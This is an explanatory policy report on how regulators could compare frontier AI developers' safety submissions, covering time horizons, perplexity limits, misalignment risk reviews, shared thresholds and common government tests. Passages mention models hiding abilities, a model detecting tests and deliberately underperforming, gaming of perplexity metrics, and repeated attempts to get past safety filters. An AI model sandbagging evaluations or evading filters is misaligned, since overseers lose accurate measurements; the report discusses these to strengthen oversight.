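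The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis without assuming that the human completion times were exact. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. Such an error would shift the horizons of every company's models in the same direction, so it should affect a ranking less than a claim that a model can do, say, a day's work.

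Equal proportional increases in an AI model's time horizon do not always represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes differed little in difficulty for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This affects the older part of the trend most, since the leading models passed the 2-to-30-minute range some time ago.

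A regulator would also have to accept gaps in coverage. As of May 2026, METR had published no horizon for GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 or Claude Opus 4.7. It publishes horizons only for public models, and a company's best model may still be internal. METR also chooses the software that gives each model its tools. This helps bring out each model's full ability, but the software may account for part of the difference between two models.

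METR warns in the title of its November update that capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Part of the reason is that METR has fewer long tasks than short ones, and more often has to estimate how long the long ones would take a person. Adding new tasks can raise the upper limit of what METR can measure, but it also makes new results less comparable with earlier ones. METR (2026) acknowledged that changing its tasks in January had slightly changed the quantity it was estimating.

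Work that a computer cannot mark is even harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes an exercise in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results matter for the staff thresholds because a company that wants to replace its researchers needs models that can choose good questions as well as write code.

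*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the time horizons that OpenAI and Google report for real work inside their companies with estimates extrapolated from ECI scores to METR's scale. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam takes this as evidence against forecasts of imminent superintelligence. For a regulator, it is mainly a reason not to compare a company's internal horizon directly with METR's, even though both are measured in hours.

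### Perplexity as a common yardstick

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that developers should use perplexity, a measure that requires no tasks, to compare models and inform shared safety standards. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he hoped the field would agree to common limits.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities it assigned to the tokens that actually came next. If it assigned 1/2 to one token and 1/8 to the next, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, as though the model were choosing among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction. The logarithm of perplexity is called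 loss, and researchers use the two almost interchangeably.

Pachocki wants developers to commit to limits they will not cross until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. To start the process, OpenAI published results for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that loss fell by about 0.022 per year until early 2026 and about 0.156 afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Few submissions contain such a long series on one fixed test.

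But the series covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Companies then use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A regulator relying on perplexity would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in that time.

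Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* tries to estimate how much progress perplexity misses. Among open-weight reasoning models, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about 52% as fast as the best models' overall capability. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, which Ivanov is unsure about, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

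Companies' published figures are not comparable with each other either. OpenAI tested its models on its own code. Even on the same text, models that divide words into tokens differently would get different perplexity scores. If two models need the same 600 bits to reproduce a passage, but one divides it into 200 tokens and the other into 250, their perplexities are 8 and about 5.3. Measuring bits per character would remove this difference.

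Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could easily create a shared dataset. They worry more about cheating, because a company under a limit would want its model to look worse than it is. In their extreme example, a model that never produces the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to something that occurs in the text.

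An auditor would notice that trick, but might struggle to tell subtler ones from honest design choices. For example, a company could change how it divides text into tokens, or train its model to predict several tokens at once. Larsen and colleagues would still welcome a limit, with a competent third party to judge such cases.

Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but argued that a limit on it would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game, and push companies towards more reinforcement learning. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Kaplan also noted that readers can compare only the shapes of the two companies' curves, because each company used its own data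 and units.

Kaplan's objections are stronger against a limit than against a reporting requirement. If companies faced no consequences for reporting a low perplexity, they would have less reason to distort the figure or change how they train their models. A regulator could then use the figure, alongside a test of the finished model, to see when pretraining sped up. It would still not learn from the figure which new dangers came with the improvement, since nobody can infer a model's hacking ability, for example, from its perplexity.

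### Why two firms' "low" can mean different things

A capability trend does not show whether a company has controlled the risk from its models. In its August report, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models with unintended goals, was low as of July 2026.

METR assessed this conclusion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

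Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can hide, that severe and widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that its safeguards would probably prevent most of the harm if a model did misbehave.

METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

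So even Anthropic and its reviewer reached "low" for partly different reasons. Two companies could differ much more, as in this invented example, in which the overall risk is the product of the other three figures:

| | Model is misaligned | A misaligned model could cause a catastrophe if nothing stopped it | Safeguards fail | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 20% | 0.1% | 50% | 0.01% |
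| Firm B | 1% | 10% | 10% | 0.01% |

Both firms could report the same low risk, 0.01%. Firm A's model is safe mainly because it is not capable enough to do much damage, while Firm B has a far more capable model and relies on good training and safeguards. If Firm A's next model were as capable as Firm B's and nothing else changed, Firm A's risk would rise from 0.01% to 1%.

The two claims also need different checks. A regulator would test Firm A's claim by looking for abilities that the firm's tests had missed, and would want a new assessment whenever the model improved. It would test Firm B's claim by examining the training and trying to get past the safeguards. Time horizons are doubling every few months, so a "low" rating that depends on weak capabilities could be out of date by the next six-monthly report.

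## Proposals for common thresholds, templates and tests

Several groups have drafted risk categories, thresholds, forms and tests for every developer to use. Most of the drafts would standardize one aspect of submissions and leave the rest to each company. There is little sign that developers have adopted them.

### Shared categories

The industry has come closest to a common list of risks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) found growing agreement on three areas: CBRN weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and advanced autonomous behaviour. Autonomous behaviour includes models that pursue goals their developers did not intend and models that automate AI research.

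Using the Forum's list would partly match categories, but the Forum found only that each member covers at least two of the three areas. The list also omits harmful manipulation, which the EU code requires companies to assess. Because the list is based on a survey of what the Forum's members already do, a company can accept it without changing anything.

The Forum's survey shows that companies measure risk against different baselines. In June 2025, Anthropic made its first assessment of a model's risk against a fixed baseline from 2023, while Microsoft, Meta and Amazon compared their models with tools already available. Suppose five models come out one after another, and each raises a novice's chance of completing some attack by one percentage point, from 2% to 7% in total. A company that compares each model with the previous one would report a one-point rise every time, while a company with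 a fixed baseline would report a five-point rise for the last model.

The Forum calls this gradual build-up "risk creep". It also says fixed baselines could put a careful company at a disadvantage if competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. It doesn't settle which baseline to use, but a regulator could avoid the choice by asking for both figures.

A month earlier, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) had described an emerging consensus on one core threshold for biological risk. A year later, the three leading companies' thresholds still differed on whom the model helps, what it helps them do, and the baseline for measuring that help.

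In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) proposes that the AI Office maintain a public taxonomy of the points in a model's life where a developer has to make a judgement that better science would not settle. Developers would place their decisions in the taxonomy and explain the principles behind them, but could still decide as they liked.

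One of her examples shows why this might help. When OpenAI tested what GPT-6 Astra could do, it counted the model's refusals as successes. This is cautious, because a model that refuses a task may well be able to do it. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks, fails 30 and refuses 20. A company using OpenAI's rule would report a score of 70%, one that counts refusals as failures would report 50%, and one that leaves them out would report 62.5% (50 of 80).

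Martino Lena suggested the taxonomy in November 2026 for the next revision of the EU code, so it has no track record yet. If every developer had to state its rule and the number of refusals in the same place, a regulator could convert one score into another. The taxonomy would therefore help most with measurement, though developers would still choose their own tests and thresholds.

### Shared forms

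A company that wants a ready-made safety framework for the EU code can copy METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) and fill in the gaps. METR released it into the public domain, and METR was still revising it in November 2025. It includes example tiers as well as headings:

- Cyber offence: the model can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that take a typical human expert eight hours.
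- Chemical and biological weapons: the model makes non-experts significantly more likely to succeed with a weapon that could kill more than 100 people.
- AI research: the model can complete, half the time, realistic machine learning projects that take experts at least eight hours, or it more than doubles researchers' speed.

If every signatory adopted these tiers, their thresholds would match much more closely. GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview would probably both have reached the cyber tier in April 2026, because each solved at least five of AISI's six longest hacking tasks on every attempt. But METR tells developers they can choose other tiers, and leaves them to define their own tier for manipulation. No developer appears to have publicly adopted the template.

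Two companies could also use the same definition of the biological tier and still disagree about whether a model has reached it. METR presumes that a model has reached the tier if it does about as well on biology benchmarks as Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which their developers had classified as a precaution. The presumption holds unless later evidence, such as a laboratory trial, indicates otherwise. The trial with 153 novices, in which people with AI did no better on the main measure, is arguably such evidence. One company could cite it to keep its model out of the tier, while another could reply that the trial was too small.

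GovAI has tackled a smaller part of the EU paperwork. Chan (2026), in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, sets out criteria for the part of the Model Report in which a company describes how it intends its model to behave. He would have the AI Office check four things:

- whether the description includes all the intended behaviour that significantly affects systemic risk
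- whether the principles are detailed enough
- how the model should handle serious conflicts between principles or instructions
- whether the company has supplied the system prompts for all its own products.

A principle such as "do not help people obtain CBRN weapons" would not be detailed enough, because it doesn't settle whether the model may give general facts about such weapons. Chan limits the check on conflicts to serious ones because a company with 30 principles has 435 possible pairs, and reading an explanation for each would be impractical.

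These criteria would help the AI Office compare what companies intend their models to refuse, but they would not show whether the models behave as intended or how capable they are. Chan published the criteria in March 2026, and neither the AI Office nor any developer is known to have used them.

The most detailed template covers only benchmark tests of chemical and biological risk. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 criteria for reporting these tests. A developer following them would state the number of questions, the exact version of the model, the safeguards active during the test, the number of runs, the human baseline and what result would prove its conclusion wrong. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts, including some from the companies, and wrote a three-page template. The criteria cover only the quality of reporting, so a developer could fill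 in the template perfectly for a poor test.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti applied the standard, which all three had worked on, to three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria they counted, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were met only partly, and seven were not met by any report. None of the three companies gave an example question or full details of how it elicited its model's capabilities.

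Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test. Google reported confidence intervals for its result, and OpenAI and Anthropic reported human scores, but none reported both. The companies could have made their reports much more comparable by adopting each other's reporting practices.

OpenAI's result on the same test shows how much the format matters. Its o3 model and the earlier o1 both scored 59% when they had to pick one correct answer to each question. The test's maker later ran both models on a harder version that required them to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI had stated which format it used, but a reader who didn't know that scores in the easier format might have reached their ceiling would have concluded that the models had stopped improving.

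The three reports came out before STREAM, so they don't show whether developers will follow it. If developers did, their submissions would report this type of test in the same form, and regulators could see where the measurements differed. McCaslin and colleagues think the standard would be fairly easy to extend to cyberattacks and AI research.

The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* is the form with the clearest record of use, but it is also the least specific. It is a voluntary questionnaire, launched in February 2025, about how organisations follow a G7 code of conduct. The OECD first published reports from 19 organisations, and the round eventually produced 25. The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* draws preliminary lessons from 20 of them.

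The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* gives every respondent the same questions in the same order, but the first question is how the respondent defines or classifies AI risks, so each can use its own categories. Some later questions need only a yes or no, such as whether the organisation uses incident reports to help identify risks. Two companies could both answer yes even if one reads every report it can find and the other reads one a year. The OECD has since produced a second version for a wider range of organisations, which should bring in more submissions but could make them more varied.

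### Converting thresholds into dollars

Even if developers used a common form, OpenAI's threshold would still be based on what a model can do and Google DeepMind's on added harm. Anterola and colleagues try to convert both into one unit, expected yearly harm. They multiply attempts by success rate and damage, and adjust for how the developer releases the model.

The paper starts with an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year and divides this between ten types of attack. It then estimates how many more attacks people would attempt if they had public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview. The table below gives the paper's figures, with the four most sophisticated types of attack combined.

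| Type of attack | Extra attempts per year | Success rate | Damage per success | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account takeover | 16 million | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Common malware | 3 million | 12% | $20,000 | $7.2 billion |
| Business email fraud | 300,000 | 20% | $250,000 | $15 billion |
| Ransomware against smaller firms | 50,000 | 30% | $550,000 | $8.25 billion |
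| Ransomware or network takeover at large firms | 5,000 | 60% | $4 million | $12 billion |
| Data theft and extortion at large firms | 2,500 | 60% | $4 million | $6 billion |
| Four types of elite attack | About 160 | 1% or less | $50 million to $10 billion | $0.25 billion |
| Total | | | | $67.9 billion |

Anterola and colleagues compare this total of $67.9 billion with the damage figure in SB 53, $1 billion. To stay below that figure, a developer would have to cut criminals' effective access to about 1.5% of what it would be under public release. They estimate that added harm would be $39.3 billion with safety filters alone, $135.8 billion if the weights were published, and $0.32 billion if only trusted customers could use the model.

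A numerical approach appeals to regulators because it includes a capability, a safeguard and a release decision in the same calculation. Two companies could argue about a number instead of the meaning of "severe", but the source of the numbers is a problem.

Anterola and colleagues chose most of their figures themselves and call them illustrative. The $500 billion figure comes from outside research, but its 90% confidence interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Access would have to fall to about 7.4% if the true figure were at the lower end, and to about 0.74% if it were at the upper end. They chose the figures for the ten types of attack to add up to $500 billion, and their figures for the effect of restricting access aren't based on measurements either. If trusted-customer schemes let through a little over three times as much harm as Anterola and colleagues assume, the total would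 rise above $1 billion.

The 60% success rate against large firms comes from Mythos Preview's six successes in ten runs of AISI's simulation, which used a network with no active defenders. Anterola and colleagues instead multiplied together estimates for each stage of a similar attack and got 8.4%. Using that figure would reduce the $18 billion from the two types of attack on large firms to about $2.5 billion.

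The sum also counts only extra attacks. If the criminals who already carry out the first six types of attack also used the model, and reached the success rates in the table, the added harm would be about $164 billion. This harm belongs in the total because the method defines the total as harm with the model minus harm without it.

The headline figure does not include defensive uses of AI, which would lower the total. Software makers can use the same models as criminals to find flaws, and email providers can use AI to block phishing. When Anterola and colleagues assume that defensive AI cancels half the harm from the four less sophisticated types of attack, the total falls to $43.1 billion. If it cancelled all of that harm, $18.25 billion would remain. They therefore still conclude that public access would take the harm above $1 billion, unless AI also proved very good at stopping skilled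 intruders.

The comparison with SB 53 is weaker because California's $1 billion threshold applies to a single incident, while the $67.9 billion is a yearly total, mostly from attacks that cost $550,000 or less each on average. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this and use the figure only as a rough reference point, but their inputs allow a more direct comparison. Only two of their ten types of attack, disruption of critical infrastructure and a compromise on a national scale, cause more than $1 billion of damage per success on average. Together they add about 0.0026 successful attacks a year, or one every 380 years.

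That probably understates the risk, because an average doesn't show the worst cases. In the model, attacks through a software supplier cause $500 million of damage on average, and AI adds about one successful attack every three years. If one in ten of those caused more than $1 billion of damage, AI would add one such incident about every 29 years. A regulator enforcing SB 53 would care far more about this figure than about the yearly total.

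The method is also poor at telling models apart. It uses a model's test result only for the two types of attack on large firms, so a model that never completed AISI's simulation would still add $49.9 billion a year, nearly three quarters of the figure for Mythos Preview. The figure for GPT-5.5 is $55.9 billion, $12 billion below Mythos Preview, but that comparison uses scores from different rounds of testing. The gap would be $3 billion using both models' April scores and $9 billion using their May scores.

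A regulator could still use the sum by fixing most of the inputs itself. If every developer had to use the same attack volumes and damages, any difference between two totals would come from the few inputs that the developers had measured. The totals might be wrong by a factor of ten, but in the same direction for everyone. For this to work, the success rates for phishing and fraud would also have to come from tests.

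Anterola and colleagues could not get that far for biological weapons. They divide an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiply the chances of getting through each to find the overall chance of success. Existing tests mostly cover the early stages, where people need information. If attackers already get through a stage 90% of the time, AI help with that stage can raise the overall chance by at most a ninth. The largest increases could come from stages that require materials and practical skill, but nobody has published estimates for these that several companies accept, and there have been too few real attacks to check any estimate against.

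How well safeguards work is the least certain part of either calculation. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* proposes that companies report this against shared benchmarks, including how often their safeguards block harmless requests. Suppose Firm A's filter stops 99% of harmful requests and 20% of harmless ones, while Firm B's stops 95% and 1%. Firm A's filter looks safer, but annoyed customers may press the firm to loosen it.

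GovAI also wants companies to report in a standard way how well their safeguards resist attack. If each version of a request has an independent 5% chance of getting past Firm B's filter, someone who tries ten versions will get at least one through about 40% of the time. A regulator told only that the filter blocks 95% of attempts would have very little idea how far it reduces access.

### The same test for every model

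Instead of trying to convert developers' results, a government institute could test every model itself. This would do more than any template to make measurements match. The institute would have to fix the following in advance:

- the version of the model, and whether its safeguards are on
- the tasks, the tools and the token budget
- the number of attempts
- how to score refusals and attempts to cheat.

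AISI's cyber simulations already come close to a common test, and the minimum cyber trigger that Anterola and colleagues propose depends on such a test. METR's time horizons provide a similar measure for software tasks. But ten runs per model are too few to rank models reliably. AISI would need about 80 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 20% and 40%. At 100 million tokens per run, that comes to about 8 billion tokens per model for a single exercise.

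A common set of tools can also favour the models that suit it. The institute could therefore test each model twice, once with the standard tools so that scores are easier to compare, and once with the developer's own tools so that scores are closer to the most the model can do.

If the institute can test only the finished product, it may not be able to tell whether a low score comes from a weak model or a strong filter. It can tell if it is also allowed to switch off the safeguards or retrain the model, but this deeper access gives outsiders more chances to steal the weights.

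Arrangements in the United States and Britain rest on the developers' cooperation. The US government announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. They give it access to major new models before and after release. By June 2026, five companies had agreed to testing before release. In Britain, AISI has published results for several companies' models. But Martino Lena points out that Anthropic gave AISI no access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to having outside evaluators work inside it.

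Anthropic may have had good reasons for both decisions. But a series of common tests is much less useful to a regulator if a company can leave out a model, because the missing model may be the one the regulator most needs to know about.

It is also unclear how much of what these institutes learn reaches the regulators who receive developers' submissions. Anyone can read the results that AISI publishes, but other findings usually have to come through the developer. Developers must pass on outside testers' reports under the EU code but not in California. New York's new office may send developers' summaries to a federal testing centre, but this does not oblige the centre to send back its own results.

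The EU could also pursue common tests through an international network that coordinates methods for testing AI. Tech Policy Press' *The EU’s Real AI Leverage Is Making Compliance the Path of Least Resistance* lists the EU among the network's ten members, along with Britain and the United States, and argues that an evaluator in one country should describe its work clearly enough for a regulator in another to interpret the results. If the members agreed on one protocol, the AI Office could use its legal power to obtain a model that a company had withheld from AISI, and the result would be comparable with others in the same series.

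Private testers could fill some of the gaps. SecureBio, which assesses models for biological risk, has tested several OpenAI models before release and has published some reports independently of the developer. It follows AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluators that it helped to write. AEF-1 makes SecureBio's work more independent and transparent, but it allows different evaluators to use different tests.

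### Arguments against standardising

A standard written too early may lock in a poor method, as the Carnegie report on SB 53 warns. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), which compares developers' frameworks with international risk management standards, describes the frameworks as agile and credits them with new mechanisms such as capability thresholds and triggers for testing. Such frameworks first appeared in late 2023, so a reporting standard written in 2022 would probably not have covered them.

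This is a good reason to give standards version numbers and expiry dates. McCaslin and colleagues intend to do part of this by updating STREAM over time. When an institute replaces a test, it can run the old and new versions on the same few models so that regulators can relate the old results to the new ones. The objection is also weak against a rule that developers report basic facts, such as the number of attempts.

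Developers may also train their models to do well on a test they know is coming. This could happen by accident if the questions end up in a model's training data. On a safety test, developers could instead be tempted to train a model to do badly, since a low score keeps it below a threshold. An institute can reduce the problem by keeping some tasks secret. Suppose it randomly assigns 20 tasks to a public set and 20 to a secret set, and a model solves 18 of the public tasks but only 10 of the secret ones. A gap that large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time, so the institute would have good reason to trust the secret score more.

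Secret tasks don't help if a model detects that it is being tested and deliberately does badly on all of them. The institute would have to look for this separately, for example by reading the model's reasoning. Outsiders can't check the quality of a secret test, so the institute would need to publish tasks when it retires them.

A standard form may also hide whatever is unusual about a model. If the form covers weapons, hacking and loss of control, a developer that finds a new danger has nowhere to report it, and a busy official may not notice the omission. In Stelling and colleagues' survey, most companies already scored near zero for looking for previously unknown risks. But a form can leave room for unexpected information. STREAM, for example, includes a question about notable disagreements over what the results mean, which an official would be unlikely to learn about from a score.

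The last worry is that detailed test reports could help someone build a weapon, help a competitor, or spoil a test by revealing its questions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* recommends giving one example question from each benchmark, with dangerous details, such as the name of a virus, removed. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a developer show sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish that body's statement about them.

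These answers deal well with hazardous information about biology. They work less well for commercial secrets, because an outsider's public assurance that something is in order doesn't let anyone compare it. A regulator that receives reports in confidence has less of a problem, which is an advantage of the EU's system over California's. Most of the information needed for a comparison, such as a test's date and token budget, is not very sensitive.

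### A shared minimum plus free text

The objections are strongest against a standard that replaces developers' own methods. A regulator could instead require every developer to complete the same short set of entries and let each decide the rest of its report. Anterola and colleagues take a similar approach to thresholds, proposing minimums that companies can exceed. The table below outlines how this might work for a whole submission.

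| What has to match | Identical for every developer | In the developer's own words |
|---|---|---|
| Category | Whether the developer assessed each of a fixed list of dangerous abilities | Any other dangers it looked for or found |
| Threshold | Whether the model reached one shared minimum, and whether the developer confirmed this or could not rule it out | Its own thresholds and verdicts, with reasons |
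| Measurement | The result of one test run by a government institute | Its own tests, with attempts, budget, tools and treatment of refusals stated for each |
| Form | Units, time period, baseline, model version and test dates | Context, disagreements and anything the form missed |

Together, the proposals supply most of the identical entries regulators would need to compare submissions, though no single proposal supplies them all. The Frontier Model Forum's three areas and the EU's four risks could provide the list of abilities. STREAM covers most of the details for reporting tests, and AISI has a working cyber test. The biggest gaps are a shared minimum for biological risk and an agreed measure of manipulation.

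A fixed minimum would also make it easier for regulators to notice when a company lowers its standards. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments over time without clearly explaining why. A company could still do this in its own part of the report, but its result against the shared minimum would appear in the same place each year.

Companies might treat the minimum as all they have to provide, and officials might encourage this by reading the table and skipping the text. The EU code partly guards against this by requiring signatories to submit all test results relevant to understanding the risks. In California, where a few sentences may satisfy the law, a short required table would probably give the public more information than some companies would otherwise have to publish.

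The shared minimum is hardest to enforce. Anterola and colleagues note that regulators could already check their proposed minimum for cyber, but that no existing body can compel the necessary audits and punish a company for missing it. They see the EU code or a successor to SB 53 as the most likely route to enforcement. Until then, a company could decline the common test, and the only consequence might be a blank entry in its row of the table.
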